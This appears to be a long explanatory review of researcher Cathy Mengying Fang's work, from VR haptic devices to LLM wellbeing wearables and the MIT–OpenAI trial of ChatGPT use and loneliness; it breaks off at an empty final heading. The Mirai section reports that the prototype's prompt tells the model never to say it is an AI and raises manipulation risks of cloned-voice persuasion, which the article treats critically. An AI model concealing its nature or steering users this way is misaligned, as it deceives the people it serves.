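# The career and research of Cathy Mengying Fang

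## Training in engineering and early work on touch in virtual reality, to 2023

Cathy Mengying Fang is a researcher in human–computer interaction (HCI), the design of computer systems for people and the study of how people use them. She was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab as of late July 2026, according to her page on the lab's website. She is the first author of her best-known work, a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT use with 981 participants, which the Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Fang began working with large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI models that produce the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, fairly late. Her early research was mostly about haptics, the technology that produces sensations of touch or resistance, and in particular about giving people something to feel in virtual reality (VR).

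HCI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where referees review full papers much as they would for a journal. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the largest of these. UIST, the Symposium on User Interface Software and Technology, concentrates on new interface techniques. CHI also publishes "extended abstracts", which are shorter papers on smaller or less finished projects. Many papers at both conferences describe prototypes. The researchers build a working device, measure it and let a few people try it. This is enough to show that an idea can work and roughly what the device feels like to use, but the researchers seldom study whether anyone would still want it after a month.

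The Media Lab divides its research among groups, each with its own theme and faculty head. The groups also collaborate, and the lab credits one project to people from Fluid Interfaces, Future Sketches and Tangible Media. Fang belonged first to Tangible Media, which works on giving digital information a physical form, and later to Fluid Interfaces.

### Carnegie Mellon and the first jobs

Fang grew up in Shanghai and earned a bachelor's degree with honours in mechanical engineering and human-computer interaction from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2020. Nearly everything she built there drew on both fields. On her student website, she listed wearable technology, consumer electronics and robotics as her interests, along with a 2016 internship on the structural parts of mobile service robots.

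Her research on touch began in the autumn of 2017 in the laboratory of Roberta Klatzky, a psychologist who studies how people perceive through their hands. *Assessment of surface rendering with 1 DoF vibration* (Snyder, Almasi and colleagues, 2021), on which Fang was third of five authors, describes the resulting device, which makes a smooth surface feel rough. A strip that senses the position of a finger sits on a 3D-printed platform mounted on the cone of a five-inch loudspeaker. As the finger slides along the strip, the cone moves up and down according to the finger's position, creating the feel of bumps. To measure how rough this felt, the team used magnitude estimation, a standard method in the psychology of perception in which people assign numbers to the strength of a sensation. The team varied the height and spacing of the virtual bumps and measured how each affected the ratings.

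In the summer of 2018, Fang was a systems engineering intern at Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets, where she built tests of human input for the company's first product. In the spring of 2019 she joined Carnegie Mellon's Future Interfaces Group, led by the HCI researcher Chris Harrison, and that summer she was a fellow at the design firm IDEO's CoLab. Her alumni page from the MIT Media Lab's Tangible Media group, *Mengying 'Cathy' Fang*, also lists Apple among the places she worked before MIT. Her later Media Lab profile also lists Microsoft.

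### Wireality: strings that stop the hand

The project she joined in Harrison's group became her first major paper. Consumer VR systems track the hands well, but when a hand reaches a virtual wall, they at most vibrate the controller, and the hand passes through. Gloves that lock the finger joints can imitate a small object held in the palm, but not a wall, because they don't stop the arm. Earlier systems that did stop the arm relied on mechanical exoskeletons or equipment fixed in the room. In *Wireality*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to stop the arm with a battery-powered wearable device that a person could buy for $50.

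The device sits on the shoulder and holds retractors, the spring-loaded reels used for keys and ID badges. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Device Simulates Feel of Walls, Solid Objects in Virtual Reality* (2020) reports that the team tried several arrangements before settling on seven strings, one to each fingertip, one to the palm and one to the wrist. The springs keep the strings taut as they unwind and rewind with the hand's movement. Each reel also has a ratchet, a toothed wheel that a small latch can block. A Leap Motion sensor on the headset tracks the hand and fingers. When the hand comes close to a virtual object, the VR software sends a command to a microcontroller, which, as PJRC's *VR Haptic Feedback System* describes, operates the latches' electromagnets through a pair of motor drivers. The latches drop, and the hand stops because the strings cannot extend any further. The latches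 release when the wearer draws the hand back.

Each finger has its own string, so the software can stop each one at a different distance. A flat wall stops all the fingertips in one plane, while a railing lets some fingers travel further than others, so the hand closes around it. Fang named the railing and the feel of irregular objects, such as statues, among the surprises of using the device.

Most of the device's performance figures follow from its use of ratchets instead of motors. Other researchers had already used strings for haptics, usually controlled by motors, but Fang objected that motors are heavy and use a lot of power. A ratchet only has to hold the string, because the force comes from the wearer's own arm. Fang and colleagues reported that a lock takes under 30 milliseconds, withstands up to 180 newtons (about the weight of an 18-kilogram load) and uses 0.024 milliwatt-hours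 of energy. At that rate, a 10-watt-hour battery, smaller than the one in most phones, would power about 400,000 locks, not counting the energy used by the sensor and other electronics. The prototype weighed 273 grams, but the hand carried only 11 grams of that, compared with 203 grams for a controller for the HTC Vive, a VR headset of the time.

In the team's own evaluation, users found the strings more realistic than other haptic techniques. The paper, with Fang as first author and Yang Zhang, Matthew Dworman and Harrison as co-authors, won a best paper award at CHI 2020. The organisers cancelled the meeting because of the pandemic, but the paper appeared in the proceedings. Fang graduated the following month.

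Wireality's strings can only pull towards the shoulder, so they resist a hand that reaches away from the body but do little to stop one that approaches an object from the side or from above. Road to VR's *Wireality is an Experimental Haptic Feedback Device Using Shoulder-mounted Strings* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limit and also the difficulty of simulating buttons and piano keys. A key has to resist a little, give way and then stop, but a locked ratchet cannot move to a new position until its latch releases. The wearer also could not lean on a virtual wall, because the force goes back into their own shoulder.

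According to VentureBeat's *VR researchers show string haptic wearable that lets you feel objects*, the hard part would be getting people to accept the look of a fairly large device that requires them to keep the arm raised. Cost was probably a smaller obstacle. Road to VR reported that the prototype cost $35, while VentureBeat gave that figure as a possible price in volume production.

Harrison's group returned to the idea five years later without Fang. In *Reel Feel*, Devrio and Harrison (2025) presented an "active" string device, again worn on the shoulder and adding almost nothing to the hand. According to Carnegie Mellon University, users preferred it to vibration for realism and immersion, and were better at judging compliance (how far an object gives when pressed). This addressed a gap in the earlier device, whose locks were either open or shut and so had trouble conveying compliance.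 The reuse of shoulder-mounted strings suggests that the basic arrangement was worth keeping.

### The user's own hands as props

Fang's next paper with Harrison, *Retargeted Self-Haptics for Increased Immersion in VR without Instrumentation* (2021), got rid of the hardware. It started from the fact that a person in VR already has a solid object within reach, their other hand. The difficulty is bringing the two hands together at the right moment without telling the user to do it.

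The technique for this is called retargeting. People in a headset see only the virtual hands that the software draws, and they guide their real hands by what they see. If the software draws a hand slightly away from its true position, the user adjusts without much thought, and the real hand ends up somewhere other than where it appears to be. For example, a user might hold a virtual nail in one hand and swing a virtual hammer with the other. When the hammer hits the nail in the headset, the software has shifted the drawn hands so that the real fist lands on the real hand holding the "nail", and the user feels the blow.

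Fang and Harrison built twelve demonstrations in three categories and had people try two from each. Participants found the experience more realistic and immersive than VR with no haptics, and the most successful category was the one in which both hands received a fitting sensation. Fang and Harrison acknowledged that a hand has the wrong texture and contour for most objects, and that people can tell they are touching themselves. They also called the design work "highly bespoke". A developer can attach a vibration to any collision in a game, whereas self-haptics needs a scene in which the user has a reason to bring both hands together. That rules out most of what people do in VR. Where the technique does apply, it costs nothing and runs on any headset that can track bare hands.

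### At the Media Lab: furniture, pillows and heart rates

By April 2022 Fang was publishing from MIT, where she joined the Tangible Media group and took a master's degree. She and a fellow student, Ruby Liu, were among the Accenture Fellows for 2022–23, according to the MIT Media Lab. The bibliography *Cathy Mengying Fang* lists six papers from 2022, including ones on displays made of Mylar sheets that inflate by static electricity, capturing a VR user's posture with cameras in the controllers, and learning calligraphy from a device that gives physical feedback.

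*VR Haptics at Home* (Fang, Suzuki and Leithinger, 2023) continued the economical approach of the earlier touch research, using furniture instead of strings or the user's hands. Fang and her colleagues acknowledge that using ordinary objects as stand-ins for virtual ones was an established idea, but researchers had mostly tested it in laboratories, with props they had picked themselves. The new question was whether people could do it in their own rooms with whatever they owned.

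Eight people took part, all with VR experience, using their own Meta Quest headsets at home or in an office. Each needed a clear tabletop, a movable chair and a small cushion or pillow. To set up a prop, the participant held the controller against the object and pressed the trigger, and the software placed a virtual object on that spot. The participant then put the controllers down and played with bare hands. The table became the ground in a game of whack-a-mole, the back of the chair became a cannon for shooting monsters, and the pillow became a cat to be stroked. Everyone also played the three games in mid-air with nothing to touch, and the researchers varied the order. After each task, participants filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 7.

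| Average rating (1 to 7) | With props | In mid-air |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual object felt real | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| The virtual object felt as if it was there | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Interaction seemed natural | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Consistent with real-world experience | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 4.02 | 2.82 |

The first four differences are large and statistically significant, but the ratings without props were very low. Even with props, the average rating for whether an object felt real was just below the middle of the scale. Ratings for fun and involvement did not differ significantly between the two versions, although several participants said in interviews that they had enjoyed the cat. Because there were only eight participants, and all of them knew which version they were playing, the safest reading is that a prop is better than no prop. How much better it would be for the average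 headset owner is unknown.

The participants' comments are more instructive than the averages. The pillow did best because its softness was much like a cat's, and its shape hardly mattered. The table stopped the hand at the right height, which made hitting moles satisfying, but one participant missed the give of a real button. The chair's swivel suited the cannon, but the cannon turned too easily for something that looked heavy. Fang and colleagues concluded that designers should choose objects for how they behave when handled, and use sound and images to supply the rest. A chair pushed across the floor could be a lawnmower, and a water bottle could be a sabre. They also recommended soft, light objects because some participants had worried about hitting a wall and one had remarked on the effort of moving the chair.

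The other paper that the Tangible Media group lists under Fang's name, *Cardiac Arrest* (Fang, Marvez and colleagues, 2022), examines what happens when people can see one another's heart rates while some of them are lying. It was published a year earlier, in the CHI extended abstracts. Fang is the first of four authors, and the last is Rosalind Picard, the MIT professor who founded affective computing, the study of machines that detect or respond to emotion.

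The game was Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and try to eliminate the others, who have to work out from talk and behaviour whom to vote out. Twenty-four people played in games of six, some online and some in person, and Fang and colleagues added visual displays of the players' heart rates. They found that players took these signals into account in their strategies and decisions. They also found moments at vital points in the game when players' heart rates moved together, and they suggest that this synchrony could serve as a measure of players coming to like-minded decisions.

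The first result is stronger than the second. It requires only that players use a heart rate when they can see it, which they plausibly do, even if it is a poor lie detector. (An innocent player's heart also speeds up under accusation.) The second is harder to interpret, because six people watching the same dramatic vote may all get excited at once without agreeing about anything, and a pilot study with 24 players can't do much to distinguish shared excitement from shared judgement. The subject was new for Fang. Her haptic devices had involved one person and a simulated object, whereas here she studied how technology changed the way people dealt with each other. She was a doctoral student in Fluid Interfaces by the time she won a fellowship for 2024–25, announced in MIT Media Lab's *Cathy Fang selected for 2024 Angela Leong Fellowship*.

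## Wearable and voice assistants in the Fluid Interfaces group, 2023 to 2025

Pattie Maes, a professor of media technology at MIT, leads the Fluid Interfaces group. She wants computers to help people think, remember and keep to their own plans, an aim that MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* calls "intelligence augmentation". Fang's work in the group draws on two of its earlier wearables. PAL used a body-worn camera to recognise activities such as working or commuting, so it could support the wearer's habits at a suitable moment. Memoro listened to the wearer's conversations and supplied forgotten details through a headset on request.

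Four colleagues appear repeatedly in Fang's papers, and all four co-authored the 2025 chatbot trial. Valdemar Danry, a graduate student who studies how AI affects people's reasoning, is second author of the paper on her sleep assistant, PhysioLLM. Samantha Chan, who works on memory aids and voice interfaces, partly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, studied cloned voices with Fang. Pat Pataranutaporn, now an assistant professor at the Media Lab, makes AI-generated characters. One of them, Future You, is a chatbot that plays the user's older self, and it reduced users' anxiety, according to *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025). Auren Liu, who studies companion chatbots and loneliness, is second author of the trial.

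Apple awarded Fang one of its 2025 Scholars in AI/ML fellowships for doctoral students. According to *Cathy Fang selected as an Apple Scholar* (Evers, 2025), universities nominate the candidates, and the award includes funding, mentoring by Apple researchers and the chance of an internship. Apple lists her under "AI for Health and Wellness", which fits most of what she built in these years.

### Building worlds and asking about objects

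Fang's first major LLM project took place outside the group, at Microsoft Research, according to MIT Media Lab's *Large Language Model for Mixed Reality*. *LLMR* (De La Torre, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared that September, describes a system that builds interactive virtual scenes from typed requests. One LLM splits a request such as "create a car" into steps, while others summarise the existing scene and select any special skills needed. Another writes code for the Unity game engine, and a further LLM checks the code before it runs. On two sets of 150 requests, the system made about a quarter as many code errors as GPT-4 alone. Eleven people tried it and found it easy to use. Fang is second of six authors and one of three credited with equal contributions. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2024.

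WatchThis, from October 2024, is a wrist-worn device for asking about things in view. Bild (2024) explains in *Point and Search* that the wearer points at an object, takes a picture and asks a question, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, answers. *WatchThis* (Fang, Chwalek and colleagues, 2024), a four-page paper in UIST's adjunct proceedings, describes the device. Fang is the first of its four authors.

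### PhysioLLM: talking about a week of sleep

A fitness watch can give its owner a sleep score every morning without making it clear how to raise it. Fang, Danry and colleagues (2024) tried to address this problem in *PhysioLLM* with a chatbot that receives an analysis of the user's data before the conversation starts.

The user exports a week of Fitbit records, including steps, heart rate, inactive time and sleep stages. Ordinary software reduces the records to daily values, plus hourly ones for steps and heart rate, and pairs each night's sleep with the previous day's activity. It then calculates the averages, the highest and lowest days, any trend over the week and the correlation between each pair of measures. The team first tried having an LLM write analysis code during the conversation, but this was too slow and not consistently accurate.

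The system uses GPT-4-turbo only after this, giving it the summary, the correlations, a graph of hourly steps and heart rate, and a short biography of the user. The model is instructed to give at least ten insights, each with supporting values and a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be the main influence on the user's sleep. The same model, with different instructions, then runs the chat, which opens with an overview and three suggested questions. The user can then ask, for example, what heart rate variability means or whether exercise seems to help. The design rules out medical diagnoses.

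Fifty people signed up for the study, but after the pilot and the dropouts 24 remained, eight for each of three chatbots. A generic chatbot had no personal data, a second had the summary of the user's week, and the full PhysioLLM had the summary, the insights and the suggested questions. Participants filled in 7-point scales about the Fitbit app, had at least ten exchanges with their chatbot, and filled in the same scales again.

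The table shows how much more the ratings changed in the two groups with personal data than in the generic group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

| Advantage over the generic chatbot (points) | Data summary only | Full PhysioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of own data | 1.01 (p = .03) | 0.77 (p = .08) |
| Motivation to improve sleep | 0.96 (p = .16) | 0.58 (p = .39) |
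| Actionable goals | 1.75 (p = .03) | 0.96 (p = .22) |
| Personalisation | 1.38 (p = .09) | 0.81 (p = .31) |

Access to personal data seems to have helped, at least with how well people felt they understood it. The LLM-generated insights, the most original part of the system, had no detectable benefit in this study. The simpler chatbot scored higher in every row, but with groups of eight, that is not much evidence against the insights. Fang and colleagues conclude that PhysioLLM outperforms both the Fitbit app and a generic chatbot. There is some support for the claim about the app, since users of the full system rated their understanding about a point higher after the chat than before it. The difference between PhysioLLM and the generic chatbot was not statistically significant on any of the four measures.

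Two sleep experts found a more specific weakness when they reviewed the system's output for one member of the research team. In that data, more sitting correlated with more deep sleep, and the LLM attributed this to the body's need to recover from activity. The experts rejected the explanation because the person had done nothing strenuous enough to need recovery. Such mistakes are hard to avoid with so little data. Over seven days, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Ten measures would give 45 pairs, and about two of those would pass by chance. An LLM told to produce ten insights can generate a plausible explanation for any of these correlations.

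One of the experts wanted the chatbot to sound less certain. The other thought the explanations might not matter, since users mainly want practical advice, such as not exercising close to bedtime. But that advice is generic, and PhysioLLM was meant to offer something more personal.

Some later systems give the LLM more control over the analysis. In WEQA, for example, an LLM selects the tools for each question and checks its evidence against outside knowledge, according to *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026). The difficulty with short records remains. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) lists PhysioLLM among the earlier systems and describes interpreting patterns over several nights as still relatively unexplored.

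### An ideal self in the user's own voice

Therapists sometimes ask people to imagine how a more confident or disciplined version of themselves would respond to a setback, which some people find hard. In *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves* (2024), Fang, Chua and colleagues used software to write this response and speak it in the person's own voice. They presented the study at CHI 2025.

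The commercial service ElevenLabs cloned each participant's voice from about a minute of speech. Participants read passages with strong positive and negative feeling, because neutral ones had produced a flat clone. They then described a real difficulty and gave five adjectives for their ideal self. GPT-4o wrote a short first-person reply with sighs and fillers such as "well" and "uh". A speech model from Hume AI read the reply expressively in another voice, and ElevenLabs converted that recording into the participant's voice while keeping the emotion. The team added this extra step because the clone sounded monotonous when it read the text directly. Each sentence took about 30 seconds to generate, and participants could adjust its positivity and expressiveness up to three times.

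The study had 60 participants, 20 in each of three groups. Each participant worked through a past failure and a habit they were struggling to form. The first group only imagined what their ideal self would say. The second read an LLM's version of what their ideal self would say, and the third read it and heard it in a clone of their own voice.

All three groups improved. Overall, participants felt more positive afterwards, and their resilience, confidence and motivation rose significantly. Their goal commitment also rose, but not significantly. The voice group ended with the highest confidence and motivation, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the voice did not consistently outperform text or imagination. The groups did not differ significantly in how vivid the ideal self seemed, how similar it seemed to the participant, or how positively participants felt about it.

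The results therefore support the exercise more than the cloned voice. But every group did the exercise, so there is no proper comparison for it either. People who have just given themselves a pep talk may well report feeling better because they think they should. Several participants were amazed by their clones, but the average rating for similarity to their own voice was only 2.9 out of 5.

Revisiting a failure also upset some people. One member of the voice group reported feeling worse after "having spent time thinking about it", but also felt more capable of forming the new habit. When explaining their failures, people who had heard the voice focused more on their own shortcomings, while the other groups said more about outside causes.

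The study did not follow participants to see whether they kept up their habits. In *My Voice as a Daily Reminder*, Kim and Song (2024) did measure behaviour in a 14-day experiment with 63 people. Participants whose alarm used their own voice completed vocabulary tasks on more days than those whose alarm beeped, but they found the alarm more uncomfortable. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) has since used a prompt very close to Fang's in a longer study of AI-generated self-encouragement.

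### Mirai and the timing of an interruption

*Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) presents a wearable designed to detect moments of temptation and speak without being prompted. Participants in the self-voice study sat down to think about a problem, whereas Mirai is meant for temptation, which usually arises while people are doing something else. The name combines "mirror" and "AI" and is also Japanese for "future". Fang and Maes developed the device with Yasith Samaradivakara and Suranga Nanayakkara of the National University of Singapore.

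The user first sets a goal such as eating well, describes the kind of person who has already achieved it, and provides a voice sample for cloning. A camera captures five frames a second. The software takes them in batches of ten, discards blurred and near-identical frames, and sends the rest to GPT-4o for a description of the scene. A second GPT module determines whether the scene is relevant to the goal. If it is, the speech agent may respond with one short first-person sentence in the user's cloned voice.

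A filter called the "debouncer" limits interruptions. It allows a response when the classifier's answer changes from no to yes, then only at every third time step while the answer stays yes. The speech agent can still remain silent. For reminders, its instructions recommend waiting until the user has stopped speaking for a while and nobody else is talking.

Fang and colleagues illustrate Mirai with three scenarios. In one, the user reaches for a soda and hears, "My body deserves better than this." In another, the voice tells a distracted worker to put the phone down. In the last, the user falters while asking for a promotion, and the voice suggests an argument to use. The main self-voice study had excluded situations that depend on another person's reaction, such as asking the boss for a raise. In a pilot, the replies generated for such situations had varied more, because they depended on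 the other person's personality and relationship with the user.

These scenarios are demonstrations, and *Mirai* appeared in the CHI 2025 extended abstracts without a user study. The prototype consisted of an ordinary webcam and Bluetooth headphones. The team measured an average latency of under a second over 100 interactions, excluding network delays. However, collecting ten frames takes two seconds, and a person can reach a can of soda in less time than that.

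That April, in a four-page position paper titled *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025) argued that an intervention works best in a limited period between thought and action. If the device intervenes too early, its prediction is often wrong, and people lose trust in it. If it waits, it has better evidence of what the person is about to do but less chance of changing it. The best moment also depends on who else is present, the stakes, the person's past experience and whether the signal is a sound, a vibration or a visual cue.

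The paper reports no experiment and gives no way to calculate the window, and some habits may not have one. If a camera cannot distinguish a glance at a chocolate bar from a decision to eat it until the hand moves, the device may recognize the decision too late to help. Fang and colleagues sensibly propose judging a device's delay against when the person needed help, as well as in fractions of a second. *Affective Agent* (2026) cites reviews in which poor adaptation to the user, and to when the user is receptive, is a persistent weakness of such interventions.

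### The wearer's own judgement

A person whose assistant speaks up at every temptation may get worse at resisting temptation without it. Fang and colleagues address this risk in the Goldilocks paper, where they argue that well-timed interventions strengthen people's agency, while badly timed or overly frequent ones create dependence. They compare badly timed AI to a hovering "helicopter parent" and give the example of a language-learning tool that corrects every error, so that the learner never has to.

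None of these studies tests that claim, which is open to doubt. A perfectly timed prompt might be the most habit-forming kind, because the wearer has no reason to manage without it. A study could test this by taking Mirai away after a few months and seeing whether people still chose the apple.

The cloned voice adds the risk of manipulation. A sentence that begins with "I", spoken in a person's own voice, may feel more like a decision they have already made than like someone else's advice. Fang and colleagues want wearables to engage fast, automatic thinking, but people are least likely to question what they hear when they think this way. Mirai's prompt instructs the model never to say that it is an AI assistant. In the self-voice paper, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such a personal voice could make people easier to manipulate, by marketers or by someone with worse intentions. They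 cautioned participants against acting blindly on the responses.

The best defence of these systems is that users choose the goals and know the voice is artificial. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* cites research in which people engage more with actions they endorse as an expression of themselves, and reminding users of their own goals could have the same effect. Fang and colleagues also designed Mirai to reframe a situation instead of solving the user's problem, although it comes close to solving the problem in the promotion scenario.

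The effect therefore depends largely on whether the words feel like the user's own. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), some participants found AI-written reframings of their experiences "robotic" or "too grand", and the gap between their current self and the AI's aspirational version could add to their stress. Fang and colleagues had raised a similar possibility for Mirai. They called for research on whether regularly hearing an idealised voice would help people take on its qualities or create an inner conflict, and whether they would eventually stop responding to it.

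The systems differ widely in how much personal data they expose. PhysioLLM sends no raw Fitbit records to the LLM, only the summary, the hourly graph and a biography without identifying details. The self-voice system relies on outside companies to process a recording that could be used for impersonation, and Fang and colleagues say open models on local machines would be better. Mirai needs a camera and microphone that are always on. Fang and colleagues suggest an indicator light, which would alert bystanders to the recording but give them no way to refuse it. Local processing at least looks feasible. Tussa, Heredia and Roy (2025) built an ear-worn device with a camera and microphone that runs its AI on the wearer's phone. Their paper, *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable*, notes that people reject continuously sensing wearables over privacy.

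## The four-week trial of ChatGPT use and its revision, 2025

Fang's studies of PhysioLLM and the cloned self-voice compared people's answers before and after a short session. Many people talk to a chatbot every day for months, some of them for company, and a short session can't show whether the habit makes them lonelier. Her four-week trial of ChatGPT use followed people for longer. In the paper posted on 21 March 2025, the team reported that voice and text chatbots affected people differently. In the revision posted on 2 October, they reported no significant differences between the chatbots, only that people who chose to use them more ended up worse off.

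### Nine conditions

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment. The researchers asked all participants to use GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They varied how the chatbot communicated and what people talked to it about. The experiment produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per participant per day.

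One group typed to the chatbot and read its replies. The other two spoke with it aloud, one hearing a neutral voice and the other an engaging, more emotionally expressive voice. In each of the three groups, some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped technology. The personal topics resembled what people discuss with companion chatbots, and the non-personal ones were closer to ordinary use of an assistant.

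The trial crossed three modes with three kinds of conversation, making nine conditions with about 109 people in each if the groups were equal. This design lets researchers use the whole sample to compare modes, with about 327 people in the text group and in each voice group, and again to compare types of conversation.

The team tracked four outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- **Loneliness** came from eight items about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, each rated from 1 to 4.
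- **Socialising with people** came from six questions about how many relatives and friends the participant was in touch with, could confide in or could ask for help.
- **Emotional dependence** covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a felt need for it.
- **Problematic use** covered excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

A higher score on either of the last two measures is not a diagnosis, although their names sound clinical. Four weeks may also be too short for the socialising score to change much, because someone who cancels a few dinners to use ChatGPT still has the same number of friends to call on.

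The Media Lab ran the trial, while OpenAI led a separate analysis of activity on ChatGPT. Staff from each organization worked on both papers. Of the trial's eleven authors, the first seven were on the Media Lab side and the last four were from OpenAI.

### What the team reported in March

Participants were, on average, slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start. The March abstract focused on differences between the conditions. Voice chatbots at first appeared better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence.

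Across every mode and type of conversation, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and more likely to report problematic use, and they socialised less. This finding attracted the most attention, and Fortune (2025) opened its report by suggesting that ChatGPT might be making "its most loyal users lonelier".

Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily harm them, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, an extract from Bloomberg's report on the day of release. She pointed out that the study had not controlled the amount of time people spent with the chatbot as a main factor and had no comparison group of people who didn't use one.

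### What changed in October

In the October abstract, Fang and colleagues report that they detected no significant effects of either the mode or the type of conversation, the two experimental conditions. Participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to score higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The abstract gives no reason for the change.

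Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the nine conditions. Participants still finished the month with similar scores, but probably not because the versions were all alike in practice.

This result is useful, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot's design makes no difference. With about 327 people in each mode, a plain comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Adjusting for starting scores would let the researchers detect a smaller difference. They were therefore unlikely to miss a large effect on the average user, but could easily have missed a small effect or one confined to a few vulnerable people.

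The October findings also do not support expecting a voice to reduce loneliness. This undermines the most obvious design advice a company might have taken from the March paper, which was to give people a voice to talk to and discourage very long sessions. Discouraging very long sessions may still be sensible.

404 Media was still quoting the older findings in 2026, after the revision, in an article about a newer experiment. The trial does not appear to have been published in a journal. MIT Media Lab's project page for it, *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, named no journal as of September 2026.

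### Assigned chatbots and chosen minutes

Random assignment makes a trial good evidence of cause. If chance alone decides who gets the engaging voice, lonely people, busy people and people going through a divorce should be spread about evenly across the groups. A difference at the end that is too large to attribute to chance must then come from the chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes asked of them, and some talked for less. The link between minutes and outcomes is therefore only correlational, as it would be in a survey, even though the trial was randomised.

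There are at least three possible explanations for a link between chatting more and being lonelier. Chatting may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking time from friends. Lonelier people may chat more because they have fewer people to talk to. Or something else may cause both, such as a participant losing a job in the second week and spending afternoons alone with nothing to do.

Adjusting for people's starting scores helps with the second explanation, because people who were lonely all along are then not counted as made lonely by the chatbot. But it can't account for the lost job, which happens after the first questionnaire. It also can't fully correct for loneliness that the first questionnaire measured badly, and an eight-item scale filled in on one day is a rough measure of how lonely someone is in general.

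The correlation with problematic use is even less surprising, because people who use the chatbot more ought to score higher on a questionnaire about excessive use. The links with loneliness and socialising are more interesting because the questions about them don't refer to ChatGPT.

Letting participants choose how long to use the chatbot also makes it harder to compare voice with text. In the March data, participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time is meant to separate the effects of a voice from those of longer conversations, but it can produce a false difference when the chatbot itself has changed how long people talk.

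Suppose that the mode has no effect on loneliness and that all three groups finish the month with the same average score. Suppose also that lonelier people talk for longer, so that within each group, each extra minute a day goes with a loneliness score 0.1 points higher. Someone who uses the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, the average for that group, then has average loneliness. Someone who uses text for 6.16 minutes a day is 1.81 minutes above the text group's average, and so is 0.18 points lonelier. Comparing people at equal minutes would therefore make the engaging voice look beneficial, even though the mode has no effect.

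| Mode | Average minutes a day (March data) | Extra minutes compared with text | False advantage over text at equal minutes (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 1.21 | 0.12 points |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 1.81 | 0.18 points |

Comparing voice and text users at equal minutes undoes the random assignment, because it compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and keenness is related to loneliness. This is a reason to distrust any claim about how voice compares with text at a given level of use, including the March claim that the benefits of voice faded among heavy users. The example doesn't prove that the March pattern arose this way, though the false advantage in it points in the same direction.

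Adjusting for time can also hide a real effect. If an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, then holding time constant would leave out harm that the voice caused. It is safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used the chatbot.

The extra minutes also don't necessarily mean that people enjoyed the voice more, because listening to a reply usually takes longer than reading it. A six-minute spoken conversation may contain no more than a four-minute typed one.

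Participants spent little time with the chatbot, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by capping some participants at five minutes and paying others to talk for an hour. Assigning the longer time would raise ethical questions if the researchers seriously expected harm. Recruiting people who already use chatbots heavily and asking half of them to cut down would avoid most of that problem.

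### The missing group and OpenAI's part in the work

Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the trial compared only different ways of using ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but ChatGPT may not have been the cause. People may have signed up at a low point and recovered anyway, or answered differently because they had seen the questions before. A group that filled in the questionnaires without using a chatbot would have helped to separate these explanations.

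Even then, the result would depend on what that group did instead. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect on people and society should be judged against what they would otherwise have been doing. Ten minutes with ChatGPT might replace a phone call to a sister or ten minutes of scrolling through bad news, and the same conversation could be harmful in one case and helpful in the other. The Media Lab trial can't distinguish these cases, and a trial with a single artificial control task couldn't either, unless the task resembled what people normally do.

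OpenAI's involvement also calls for some caution, because its employees co-wrote a study of whether the company's own product harms people. The finding that no version of the chatbot did worse than another is convenient for OpenAI. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is much less convenient, and the team reported it in both versions of the paper. The abstract shows no sign that the conclusions were bent to suit OpenAI, but a replication without the company would be stronger evidence, particularly if it included people who don't use chatbots.

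### Emotional use on ChatGPT itself

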